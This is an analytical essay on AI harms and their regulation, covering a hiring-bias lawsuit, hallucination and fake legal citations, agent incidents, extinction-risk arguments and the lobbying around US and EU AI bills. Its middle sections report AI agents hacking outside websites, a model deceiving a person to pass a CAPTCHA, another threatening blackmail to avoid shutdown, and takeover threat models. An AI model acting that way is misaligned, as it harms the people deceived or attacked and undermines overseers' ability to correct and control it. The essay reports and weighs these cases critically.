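In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells human resources software. According to HR Dive (2026), he alleged that companies using Workday's screening tools had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. The case now covers race, sex, age and disability, mostly under the theory of disparate impact, which doesn't require applicants to prove that anyone meant to discriminate.

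Judge Rita Lin has let most of Mobley's lawsuit against Workday go ahead. In May 2025 she allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a nationwide claim of age discrimination, although Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) noted that Mobley only had to clear a low bar at that stage. In March 2026 she ruled that job applicants, and not only employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. In June she also let the applicants use California law. Lawyers on *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris, pointed out that she treated Workday as potentially liable for its own part in hiring decisions, even though its customers are the employers.

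The applicants then asked the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone the tools had screened. Duane Morris reported that the applicants' experts found a racial gap in rejections more than 18 standard deviations from what chance would produce, and a gap between men and women of more than 15. The applicants also argued that rejections at night and on weekends, soon after people had applied, suggested that no human had looked at the applications.

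A gap of 18 standard deviations practically rules out chance, but the gap can still be small. Suppose a million people from each of two groups apply, and the software passes 10% of one group and 9.24% of the other. That difference is about 18 standard deviations, yet the lower rate is 92% of the higher one, well above the 80% below which US agencies usually suspect disparate impact. The 18 standard deviations also don't show whether the groups applied for similar jobs with similar qualifications.

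*Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reported on 10 November 2026 that Workday had asked the court not to let the applicants proceed as a group, arguing that they couldn't show the tools had affected them all in the same way. More than 15,000 people had joined the age claim by then, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*. Workday also said that most of its customers had never used the feature that compares an applicant's skills with those in the job posting, one of the three features at issue. Judge Lin will hold a hearing on the wider class in March 2027.

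Workday denies discriminating and says its tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. But a model can still discriminate through proxies for these traits. One applicant, a cancer survivor with asthma, alleges that the software could infer illness from employment gaps and patterns of medical leave. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. Lawsuits like this one are still rare, but Boursorama cited experts who think this is partly because many applicants don't know that software screened them. The small number of cases is therefore poor evidence that the harm is uncommon.

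### Error rates and invented citations

It is well established that language models hallucinate, but the rate depends heavily on the questions. A July 2025 Brookings commentary reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 made up answers about 37% of the time, compared with nearly 60% for the earlier GPT-4o. These figures come from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI deliberately made difficult, so they are not error rates for everything the models write. Progress was also uneven, since OpenAI's newest reasoning models at the time, which work through a problem before answering, hallucinated more than its previous systems.

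Searching for sources before answering reduces hallucination but doesn't eliminate it. Legal research companies sell tools that search a database of real cases and write an answer from what they find. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which such tools still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. This result is more worrying than a chatbot's score on deliberately hard questions, because lawyers pay for these products to get correct citations.

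OpenAI researchers argued in 2025 that hallucination persists partly because training and testing reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of getting a date right scores 0.2 points on average if it guesses and zero if it answers "I don't know". Developers who want high scores will therefore end up with models that guess. If the test deducted half a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would average 0.2 minus 0.4, or −0.2 points, and guessing would raise the model's average score only when its chance of being right was above one in three. If this explanation is right, developers could reduce hallucination by changing how they score models, but customers would get more refusals to answer.

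Court records show some of the consequences of hallucination. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court cases worldwide that involve material AI made up, including a 2023 New York case in which a lawyer submitted case law invented by ChatGPT. The list had 116 cases in May 2025 (Willison, 2025) and about 712 by December (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). By 4 June 2026 it had 1,545, about 13 times the May 2025 count (*Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

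More lawyers were using the models, and judges and opposing lawyers had learned to check citations, so the growth doesn't mean that models became 13 times less accurate. The list also leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed. Still, it shows that years of publicity and penalties have not stopped people from relying on false output, even in court. Opposing lawyers there have every reason to look for mistakes, while a patient who asks a chatbot about a drug usually has nobody checking the answer.

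### What AI agents have done

The best evidence for catastrophic risk is also recent. In 2026, agents from leading labs hacked into outside websites, including Hugging Face's. According to the Associated Press, the independent evaluator Transluce revealed that OpenAI's agents also hacked US and Australian government websites. The companies were partly to blame because they had failed to confine the agents to their test environments.

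These incidents show that agents can attack organisations nobody told them to attack, and that the developers of the most advanced models can't always prevent it. It isn't clear from them whether any agent wanted lasting power or meant to hurt anyone. Amodei's scenario of a swarm that takes over the internet assumes much more capable agents than these.

Researchers have also seen troubling behaviour in staged tests. In one described by Brookings, GPT-4 pretended to be visually impaired so that a person would help it get past a test that keeps out automated programs. In another, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened to reveal an extramarital affair to avoid being shut down. These tests show that models can deceive or threaten people under some conditions, but because researchers chose those conditions, the tests don't show how often models would do so in ordinary use.

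AI companies also set capability thresholds, which are levels of skill in fields such as hacking or biology at which they promise stronger safeguards. Test results showing that a model has crossed a threshold are useful evidence that it might help someone carry out an attack, but they are little evidence of what the model would do by itself. The results are also hard to compare because AI safety testing has no universal standards, as Andrew Strait, who recently left the UK's AI Security Institute, told the Associated Press.

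### From misbehaving agents to extinction

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has set out the main argument that leads from faulty agents to the end of humanity. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers will be able to build very capable agents that make and carry out plans, and will have strong incentives to do so.
2. Agents with the goals people intended will be much harder to build than agents with faulty goals that still look good enough to release.
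3. Some of the faulty agents will seek power over people.
4. This will grow until humanity as a whole has lost control, which would be an existential catastrophe.

The third step relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will want some of the same things because those things help them reach their goals. Bengio's example was survival, and others are money and computing power.

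Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that an agent wouldn't necessarily seek power just because it would help achieve a goal, since the agent may care about other things too. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. An agent could also seek some power without seeking so much that humanity permanently lost control. The argument for extinction risk requires that agents be likely to go that far, and Thorstad thinks its defenders haven't shown this.

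Thorstad accepts that training can produce faulty goals. One agent's reward depended on how few dry tomato plants it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, then started collecting keys and ignoring the chests. But these were simple systems, and he thinks language models understand much better what people mean. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. The model answered that it would not, because its aim was to save lives.

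This is the weakest part of Thorstad's case. A model's answer in a conversation is poor evidence of what it will do during a long task. The agents that hacked outside websites in 2026, for example, could probably have explained why hacking is wrong. However, he is right that the faults seen so far fall far short of an attempt to disempower humanity.

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents will seek power. The best-known result, published by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, is that for most possible sets of goals, an agent does best by keeping its options open. In a simplified version, an agent can either shut down or go through a door and settle in one of two rooms. There are six ways to assign the values 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown and the two rooms. Shutdown has the highest value in two of them, and one of the rooms does in the other four. An agent that wants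 the highest value will therefore go through the door in two-thirds of cases, simply because the door leads to two of the three outcomes.

Thorstad shows what is wrong with this kind of counting by replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a closed area with many harmless states, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has eight states and there are still two rooms, the highest value falls in Dreamland in 80% of the possible orderings. By the same reasoning, most agents would go there and stay, and people could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If a defender of the theorem replied that a clever agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as the same, then the number of states would not matter much, and counting them could not show that agents will avoid shutdown either.

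His second objection is that training doesn't pick goals at random. There are many more ways to harm an old woman crossing the street than to help her, but that doesn't make most people likely to harm her. To predict how an agent will behave, researchers need to know which goals its training tends to produce, and the theorem doesn't cover training. The theorem also mainly concerns whether an agent would resist shutdown. That matters a great deal if the agent already has a dangerous goal, but it doesn't explain where the goal would come from.

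Thorstad has found a gap in the argument, but he has not shown that extinction is unlikely. Better evidence about how training shapes goals could strengthen the argument or weaken it further. His objections don't apply to deliberate misuse, such as making a biological weapon, because a person supplies the goal.

### What researchers think

Thorstad acknowledges that many AI researchers have said in surveys that they are sympathetic to claims about existential risk. Most experts in the Pew survey were also highly concerned about false information and biased decisions.

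Researchers were more sceptical about how soon the most powerful systems would arrive. Brookings cited a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional body, in which 76% of 475 researchers thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. This supports LeCun's view of language models over Amodei's, but the question concerned only one route to general intelligence, not whether it would be dangerous.

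Opinions on this subject also go out of date quickly. In July 2025 Brookings saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. By September 2026 OpenAI's agents were, by its own account, doing some of that research under human direction. This is much more evidence than Brookings saw in 2025, though it isn't the runaway self-improvement that Brookings was discussing.

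Experts who disagree about extinction mostly disagree about the future. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract guests' arguments from the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview programme. It then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones to find the underlying disagreements. About 40% concerned what causes what, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts and 11% values.

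LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether people could recover from a serious failure. LeCun expects good AI systems to help contain bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks permanent control would require extremely complex software to run for a century without a single bug.

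Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts, and they often didn't state their values, so the models had to infer them. Koçak and colleagues also compared people who are optimistic and pessimistic about extinction, whereas a civil-rights lawyer and an AI executive arguing over which harm to address first might disagree much more about values.

### Why people who accept the same facts rank the risks differently

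How present harms compare with existential risk depends heavily on the forecast, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that false medical advice and wrong decisions by AI systems kill 1,000 people a year. This number is invented, because audits and error rates don't add up to a total number of people harmed. Suppose also that an AI disaster would kill all 8 billion people alive, and that its probability in a given year is *p*. Multiplying the deaths by their probability gives an expected 8 billion × *p* deaths per year from the disaster.

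The two harms are equal when 8 billion × *p* is 1,000, so *p* is 1 in 8 million. If the yearly chance is higher than that, the disaster is the larger expected harm. The table compares this threshold with estimates from earlier in the debate, each spread evenly over the years it covers.

| Estimate of extinction from AI | Chance per year | Expected deaths per year | Larger expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
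| Ng's hypothetical calculation: 1 in 10 million over a century | 1 in 1 billion | 8 | Present harm |
| The same calculation with a 10% chance at each of its three steps: 1 in 1,000 over a century | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | Disaster |
| Hubinger's estimate, taken as 10% over a decade | 1 in 100 | 80 million | Disaster |

Ng and Hubinger could agree on every audit, court case and incident with an agent, care equally about each life, and still reach opposite conclusions about which risk is greater, because their estimates of the yearly chance of extinction differ by a factor of 10 million. Doubling the number of present deaths from 1,000 to 2,000 would only raise the yearly chance at which extinction outranks present harms from 1 in 8 million to 1 in 4 million.

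The comparison also depends on how many people the disaster would kill. If it killed 10 million people instead of everyone, it would be the larger expected harm only at a chance above 1 in 10,000. A longtermist would also count people who would never be born. With 8 trillion future lives at stake, another invented number, the disaster would be the larger expected harm at any chance above 1 in 8 billion.

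### Objections to the calculation

The obvious objection is that nobody knows *p*, and the first two rows of the table differ only in assumptions that nobody can check. If a guess multiplied by billions of deaths can outweigh any observable harm, anyone with a frightening enough story can claim that their risk should be the government's top priority. Thorstad thinks international concern about existential risk calls for a correspondingly strong argument.

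People who fear catastrophe can reply that refusing to estimate *p* doesn't avoid the choice. A government that spends nothing on preventing a disaster is acting as though the chance were very low, and it has no better evidence for that number. They can also say their case doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. Amodei and Hubinger think the danger is large, and almost anyone would take a 1% chance per year seriously. This is a good reply to the complaint about frightening stories, but it requires them to defend their large estimates, and the evidence from agents so far doesn't come close to confirming those.

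A government also needs to know what its money would achieve. Suppose $100 million could either prevent 300 of the 1,000 present deaths each year or reduce *p*, the yearly chance of disaster, by 1% of its value. The second option would save 80 million × *p* lives a year on average, so it would be better only if *p* exceeded about 1 in 267,000. If the money reduced *p* by only 0.01% of its value, *p* would have to exceed about 1 in 2,700. These figures are invented, but they show that reducing the larger harm can still be a worse use of the next $100 million.

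This objection favours work on present harms, where it is easier to check whether a measure works. Brookings argued similarly in 2025 that resources were limited and there was still plenty of time to work on superintelligence. Someone with Hubinger's estimate would not be persuaded. Even in the less favourable of the two cases, a 1% yearly chance would mean the money saved 8,000 lives a year on average. The objection is stronger against measures that might do nothing, or might make things worse by giving the lead to less careful developers. Some work could also help with both risks. Brookings thought that research on the faults of today's models might provide clues for controlling future ones.

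Adding up deaths also ignores who bears the harm. Discrimination falls on groups that have often suffered it before, while the companies that profit from the software bear little of the harm. A lawmaker could give these harms extra weight, but that alone wouldn't settle the dispute. Counting each present death ten times would move the flipping point from 1 in 8 million to 1 in 800,000, a small change compared with the gap between Ng and Hubinger.

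Many civil-rights advocates would reject weighing the two kinds of risk against each other. Under US law, people have a right not to suffer discrimination at work, and an employer can't defend a biased tool by showing that the money for testing it would save more lives elsewhere. That is a strong reason to enforce discrimination law whatever the chance of extinction. It is less useful for dividing a research budget, because money spent on one danger can't be spent on another, and because the people a catastrophe would kill also have rights.

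## How companies lobbied on laws against catastrophic risk

In 2024 California's legislature debated a bill that would have required AI developers by law to guard against catastrophe. OpenAI and Google opposed it, although the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement a year earlier. Anthropic asked for a weaker version, and Musk supported the bill.

### California's SB 1047

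State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have applied to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. Outside auditors would have checked the developer's compliance every year, and the developer would have had to report any safety incident to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

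OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener on 21 August 2024 to oppose the bill. He argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that risks to national security were a matter for Congress. Wiener replied that the letter didn't criticise a single provision. He added that companies couldn't avoid the bill by leaving California, since it covered anyone doing business there.

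Kwon's preference for federal law was consistent with Altman's 2023 request to the Senate for a federal agency. But the federal bills OpenAI supported in 2024 would have required much less of developers. One of them, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would mainly have given the government's AI testing institute a permanent legal basis. Congress hadn't passed it by June 2026, when a larger draft bill incorporated its text, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Until Congress acts, a company that opposes state laws in favor of federal ones has no new duties.

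In July, Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if Wiener amended it. It wanted developers to be liable after a catastrophe if their safety plans had been inadequate, rather than have the state enforce safety standards before any harm occurred. It also wanted to drop a proposed state agency. Wiener removed the agency and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before harm occurred. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that he wasn't certain. Liability is a weak remedy for the irreversible disasters Amodei fears most, though the threat of it might make developers more careful.

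Meta's letter to Wiener focused on open models. Like Ng, Meta objected to holding the original developer liable for what others did with a retrained model, and it argued that the liability would lead companies to stop releasing models openly. Google also wrote to Wiener with objections. Meta's leaders had never signed the extinction statement, so its lobbying matched its public position. Google's lobbying is harder to reconcile with Hassabis's signature, although someone can fear extinction and still think a bill is badly written.

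Musk posted on 26 August that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill, which could have applied to his company, xAI. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies also urged Newsom to sign it.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. This is close to Montgomery's and Ng's case for regulating how AI is used, and a hiring tool is a good example of the systems he described. But a year later Newsom signed a law that also applies to developers based on their computing power and size. The new law differed mainly in requiring much less of them.

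### Transparency laws in three states

The new law, SB 53, was Wiener's second attempt. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and puts most of its duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. SB 53 doesn't require outside audits or a shutdown mechanism, and it doesn't forbid releasing a dangerous model. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

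Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it in September 2025. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August without endorsing the bill, asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's voluntary code for AI models or agreed to safety tests with the federal government. After Newsom signed, OpenAI welcomed the law's provisions for coordinating with federal rules, and Meta called the law a positive step.

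SB 53 required little change from these companies. Anthropic pointed out in its endorsement that it and other leading labs already published safety plans and test results. The law still matters because a company under commercial pressure can no longer quietly stop publishing them.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on training. It prohibited them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53, with the $500 million revenue threshold and no ban on release. Anthropic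 and OpenAI then spoke in favour of it. New York kept one stricter rule, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

Illinois passed the third such bill, SB 315, shortly before the first big federal proposal came out in June 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Anthropic backed SB 315 as well.

California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, had no size threshold because it was voluntary. A developer could ask a state-approved private body to certify its model, and the certificate would help the developer defend itself if someone injured by the model sued. Supporters hoped that competing certifiers would keep up with the technology better than a legislature could. However, certifiers that depend on developers for business have a reason to be lenient, and injured people would find it harder to win their cases.

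### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

In 2023, when the EU was close to finishing its AI Act, Mistral lobbied against binding rules for general-purpose models, which people can adapt to many tasks. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of such models follow codes of conduct, initially with no penalties for breaking them.

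Mistral got only part of what it wanted. The final Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to meet transparency and copyright rules, with some exemptions for open models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses "systemic risk", meaning a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. This threshold is a tenth of California's, so it covers more models, and it doesn't depend on revenue.

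The EU published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that developers can follow to show they comply with these rules. The code has a chapter each on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and it names four risks that developers must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
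- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The first draft, from November 2024, had also listed large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, discrimination was on a list of further risks for companies to consider. The final code covers it under "fundamental rights", one of several broad areas where developers should look for additional systemic risks. A developer can therefore conclude that discrimination by its model isn't a systemic risk and leave it out of the detailed assessment.

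There is a reasonable argument for treating discrimination separately from systemic risk. The Act ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models, and a small, old model can discriminate as badly as a new one. The Act also has separate rules for high-risk systems such as hiring software. But thousands of employers might use tools built on the same model. If it marks down applicants with gaps in their employment, someone who took two years off to care for a parent could face the same disadvantage with all of those employers.

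OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Cohere and Mistral signed all three chapters of the code. Mistral thereby promised to follow detailed guidance on rules it had fought two years earlier. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions overreach, which fits Musk's habit of supporting measures against catastrophe while resisting other rules. Meta signed none of the chapters, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta and xAI must still obey the Act, but they have to show in some other way that they meet the requirements covered by the chapters they didn't sign.

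### From a moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

In the United States, many companies wanted Congress to override state AI laws. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI rules for companies that worked voluntarily with the federal government. Congress then considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic lobbied members of Congress to vote against the moratorium and that this angered Trump's staff. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

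The industry argues for preemption mainly on the grounds that following different rules in each state is costly. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The association also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, but this estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Most of the 131 laws were probably not about catastrophic risk, so the count is weak evidence of the cost of complying with SB 53 and RAISE, which require similar documents.

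On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that these laws included a California requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data. Gebru, Bender and their colleagues had asked in 2023 for developers to disclose training data, so the draft would have removed a protection against present harms while regulating catastrophic ones.

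*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two industry groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions, objected to its preemption of state laws, as did the consumer group Public Citizen and safety groups. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the draft would turn a floor under state legislation into a federal ceiling.

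Obernolte and Trahan revised the parts on advanced models and introduced them on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. The bill covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and sorts developers into three tiers:

| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
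| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Give a licensed outside body continuing access to assess whether risks are under control |

A developer has to pass both financial tests to enter a higher tier. A lab that spent $3 billion of investors' money but had no product to sell would stay in the lowest tier, even if its model were as dangerous as OpenAI's.

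Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer has acceptably controlled catastrophic risk if the model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of both. An outside assessor's verdict could therefore depend on how likely they think extinction is, which Ng and Hubinger disagree about. A large enough promised benefit, such as a cure for cancer, could also justify accepting a large risk.

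The bill's strongest provision would let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to stop training, releasing or internally using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In an emergency, the Secretary could act without warning. This first order would last up to 45 days, and the developer could request a hearing where the Secretary would have to justify it. A court could normally intervene only after the Secretary issued a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

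The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower than the June draft's. States could not impose new duties on developers regarding independent audits, incident reporting or the disclosure of catastrophic risks from frontier models. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the laws the preemption targets. States could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI. General laws would also stay in force, so an employer that used a biased hiring tool would remain subject to state discrimination law.

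Safety advocates praised the bill. In comments collected by Trahan's office, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he thought passing it would be hard. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit, supported the bill's licensed assessors, arguing much as supporters of SB 813 had that the technology moves too fast for fixed rules. The collection quoted no AI developers, but that doesn't prove that the companies opposed the bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo said in September that large developers supported disclosure and outside audits.

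Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating a separate bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. They were discussing a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Under the bill, the government could block an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in court. OpenAI and Anthropic had disagreed over the talks, which also covered preemption of state laws.

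On 19 November, after the Democrats' election victory, Trahan outlined a rewrite of the FRONTIER Act. It would set a minimum standard and override only weaker state laws. It would also require more incident reports and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, according to Lau and colleagues. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asked who would decide whether a state law was more protective than a federal floor. Suppose the federal law gave every frontier developer 15 days to report an incident, while a state gave the biggest developers three days and exempted the rest. The state law would be stricter for the biggest developers and weaker for the others. A court might reach a different answer depending on whether it compared the laws rule by rule or as a whole.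 A floor would also leave in place most of the differences between state laws that companies wanted Congress to remove.

### Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act

On 16 October 2026, Politico published the draft AEGIS Act, a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. A spokesperson quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* said the bill represented the proposals in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework from June, including tests and independent evaluators. The draft would also require developers to protect whistleblowers, and would give evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department.

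Most of the anger was about how the government could stop a model. The bill would allow this only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that even then the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and that no other part of the federal government could suspend a model.

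The FRONTIER Act would let officials order a model offline immediately if they discovered it was about to help someone release a virus, with any dispute to follow. Under Anthropic's draft, they would first have to convince a judge. In comments collected by thezvi, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said officials would also have to show that nothing short of stopping the model would work, and the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. He concluded that the draft would probably make it harder for a court to stop a dangerous model than it already was.

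Anthropic had its own reasons to fear a powerful Commerce Department. In February the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon, and in June the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Bullock acknowledged that a president who disliked a company could abuse emergency powers, so even someone who took safety seriously might want to limit them. The danger of abuse is a good argument for quick review by a judge, but a weaker one for making the judge's test so demanding, since a lower standard of proof would still let the judge reject an order meant to punish a company.

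Preemption drew almost as much criticism. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but leave civil-rights and child-safety laws alone. In June Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, thought the draft did not meet that standard because it was weaker than the June framework and, in places, than existing state law. Calvin also read one provision as stopping state courts from suspending a model. This could have mattered almost immediately, because eight states were suing OpenAI and asking the court to bar further tests of advanced models until the company had adequate safeguards.

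The draft was also weaker than the FRONTIER Act on evaluators, who would register with the government but not need a licence. Developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Bullock expected evaluators to compete for customers by offering the cheapest and least demanding inspections. But he liked that the draft would keep evaluators at work continuously and give them better access to information, and he credited Anthropic with doing more than other leading labs.

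Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied to the critics in a statement quoted by thezvi. He promised to rewrite the preemption clause so that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. He defended the need to go to court to stop a model, but conceded that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the process to the one for urgent dangers at work, where US law also sends officials to a judge. But as thezvi pointed out, workplace safety law lets the judge issue a temporary order before the employer hears about the case.

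Cimino said the threshold came directly from California law but that it was probably time to reconsider it. He also pointed to improvements that critics had overlooked. A court could stop a lab from using a dangerous model internally, which a rule limited to public releases would not allow, and developers would have to report a model that broke out of its test environment and got into outside systems. He said Amodei's ideas for slowing down the industry were missing because Anthropic was still working out how to turn them into law.

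That explains why the draft lacked a speed limit, but not why it was weaker than a bill already before Congress. thezvi suspected that Anthropic was protecting its business and wanted a Republican Congress to pass preemption in its last months. A less cynical explanation is that Anthropic wrote what it thought could pass. Cimino did say that some members of Congress would not support a bill without preemption. Either way, Anthropic had privately proposed weaker emergency powers than two members of Congress had introduced in July, even though it was publicly warning about a takeover of the internet. In November Amodei asked for a federal floor, which was closer to Trahan's rewrite than to the leaked draft.

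### Three cases under the threshold

An AI agent that breaks into another company's systems without hurting anyone could meet the draft's test, because a cyberattack is one of the three causes it lists. Someone would have to show that the agent was about to injure people on a large scale or do more than $1 billion in damage, which could be the total across many companies hit in one attack. The attack on Hugging Face did too little damage by itself to qualify, but the test concerns future risk, so officials could use a small attack as evidence that the same agent was about to carry out a much larger one.

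thezvi wrote that an incident like the one at Hugging Face "would not trigger anything" under these thresholds. He was probably right about stopping the model. By Cimino's account, though, the developer would still have to report the break-in, because the reporting rule for escaped models doesn't depend on the amount of damage. The FRONTIER Act would also probably require a report, since it counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident.

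A hiring tool that wrongly rejected 100,000 applicants would not qualify as a catastrophic risk. If each applicant lost $20,000 in wages, the total loss would be $2 billion, twice the $1 billion threshold, but the tool would not have made a weapon, attacked a computer system or escaped anyone's control. The FRONTIER Act also covers models that commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, but not unlawful discrimination. Even without a list of causes, the applicants' losses might not count. The Act counts only property damage or loss, which probably doesn't include wages from a job someone never had, and the damage must come from a single incident, not thousands of separate decisions. Most hiring tools would also use too little computing power to count as frontier models.

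A fabricated legal citation might well come from a frontier model, since lawyers use the same chatbots as everyone else. But it wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk, because inventing a court case isn't a cyberattack or an escape from control. The losses are also far too small. If each of the 1,545 cases on Charlotin's list in June 2026 had cost $100,000, the total would be about $155 million, spread across separate incidents. A false answer could count if it helped someone make a biological weapon, but not merely because many people relied on it.

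## How companies lobbied on laws against discrimination and false output

Laws on catastrophic risk do not cover a hiring tool that wrongly rejects thousands of people, but a law Colorado passed in 2024 would have. In May 2026, before companies had to comply with that law, the state replaced it with a much weaker one. Technology companies and other businesses had lobbied against the original for two years, and by then xAI and the Trump administration were fighting it in court. Legislators have written fewer rules on false output, so people harmed by it mostly rely on older laws about defamation, personal data and consumer protection.

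### Colorado's 2024 law

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, decisions about education, jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. The bill required both developers and "deployers" of these systems, such as employers that used them, to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination.

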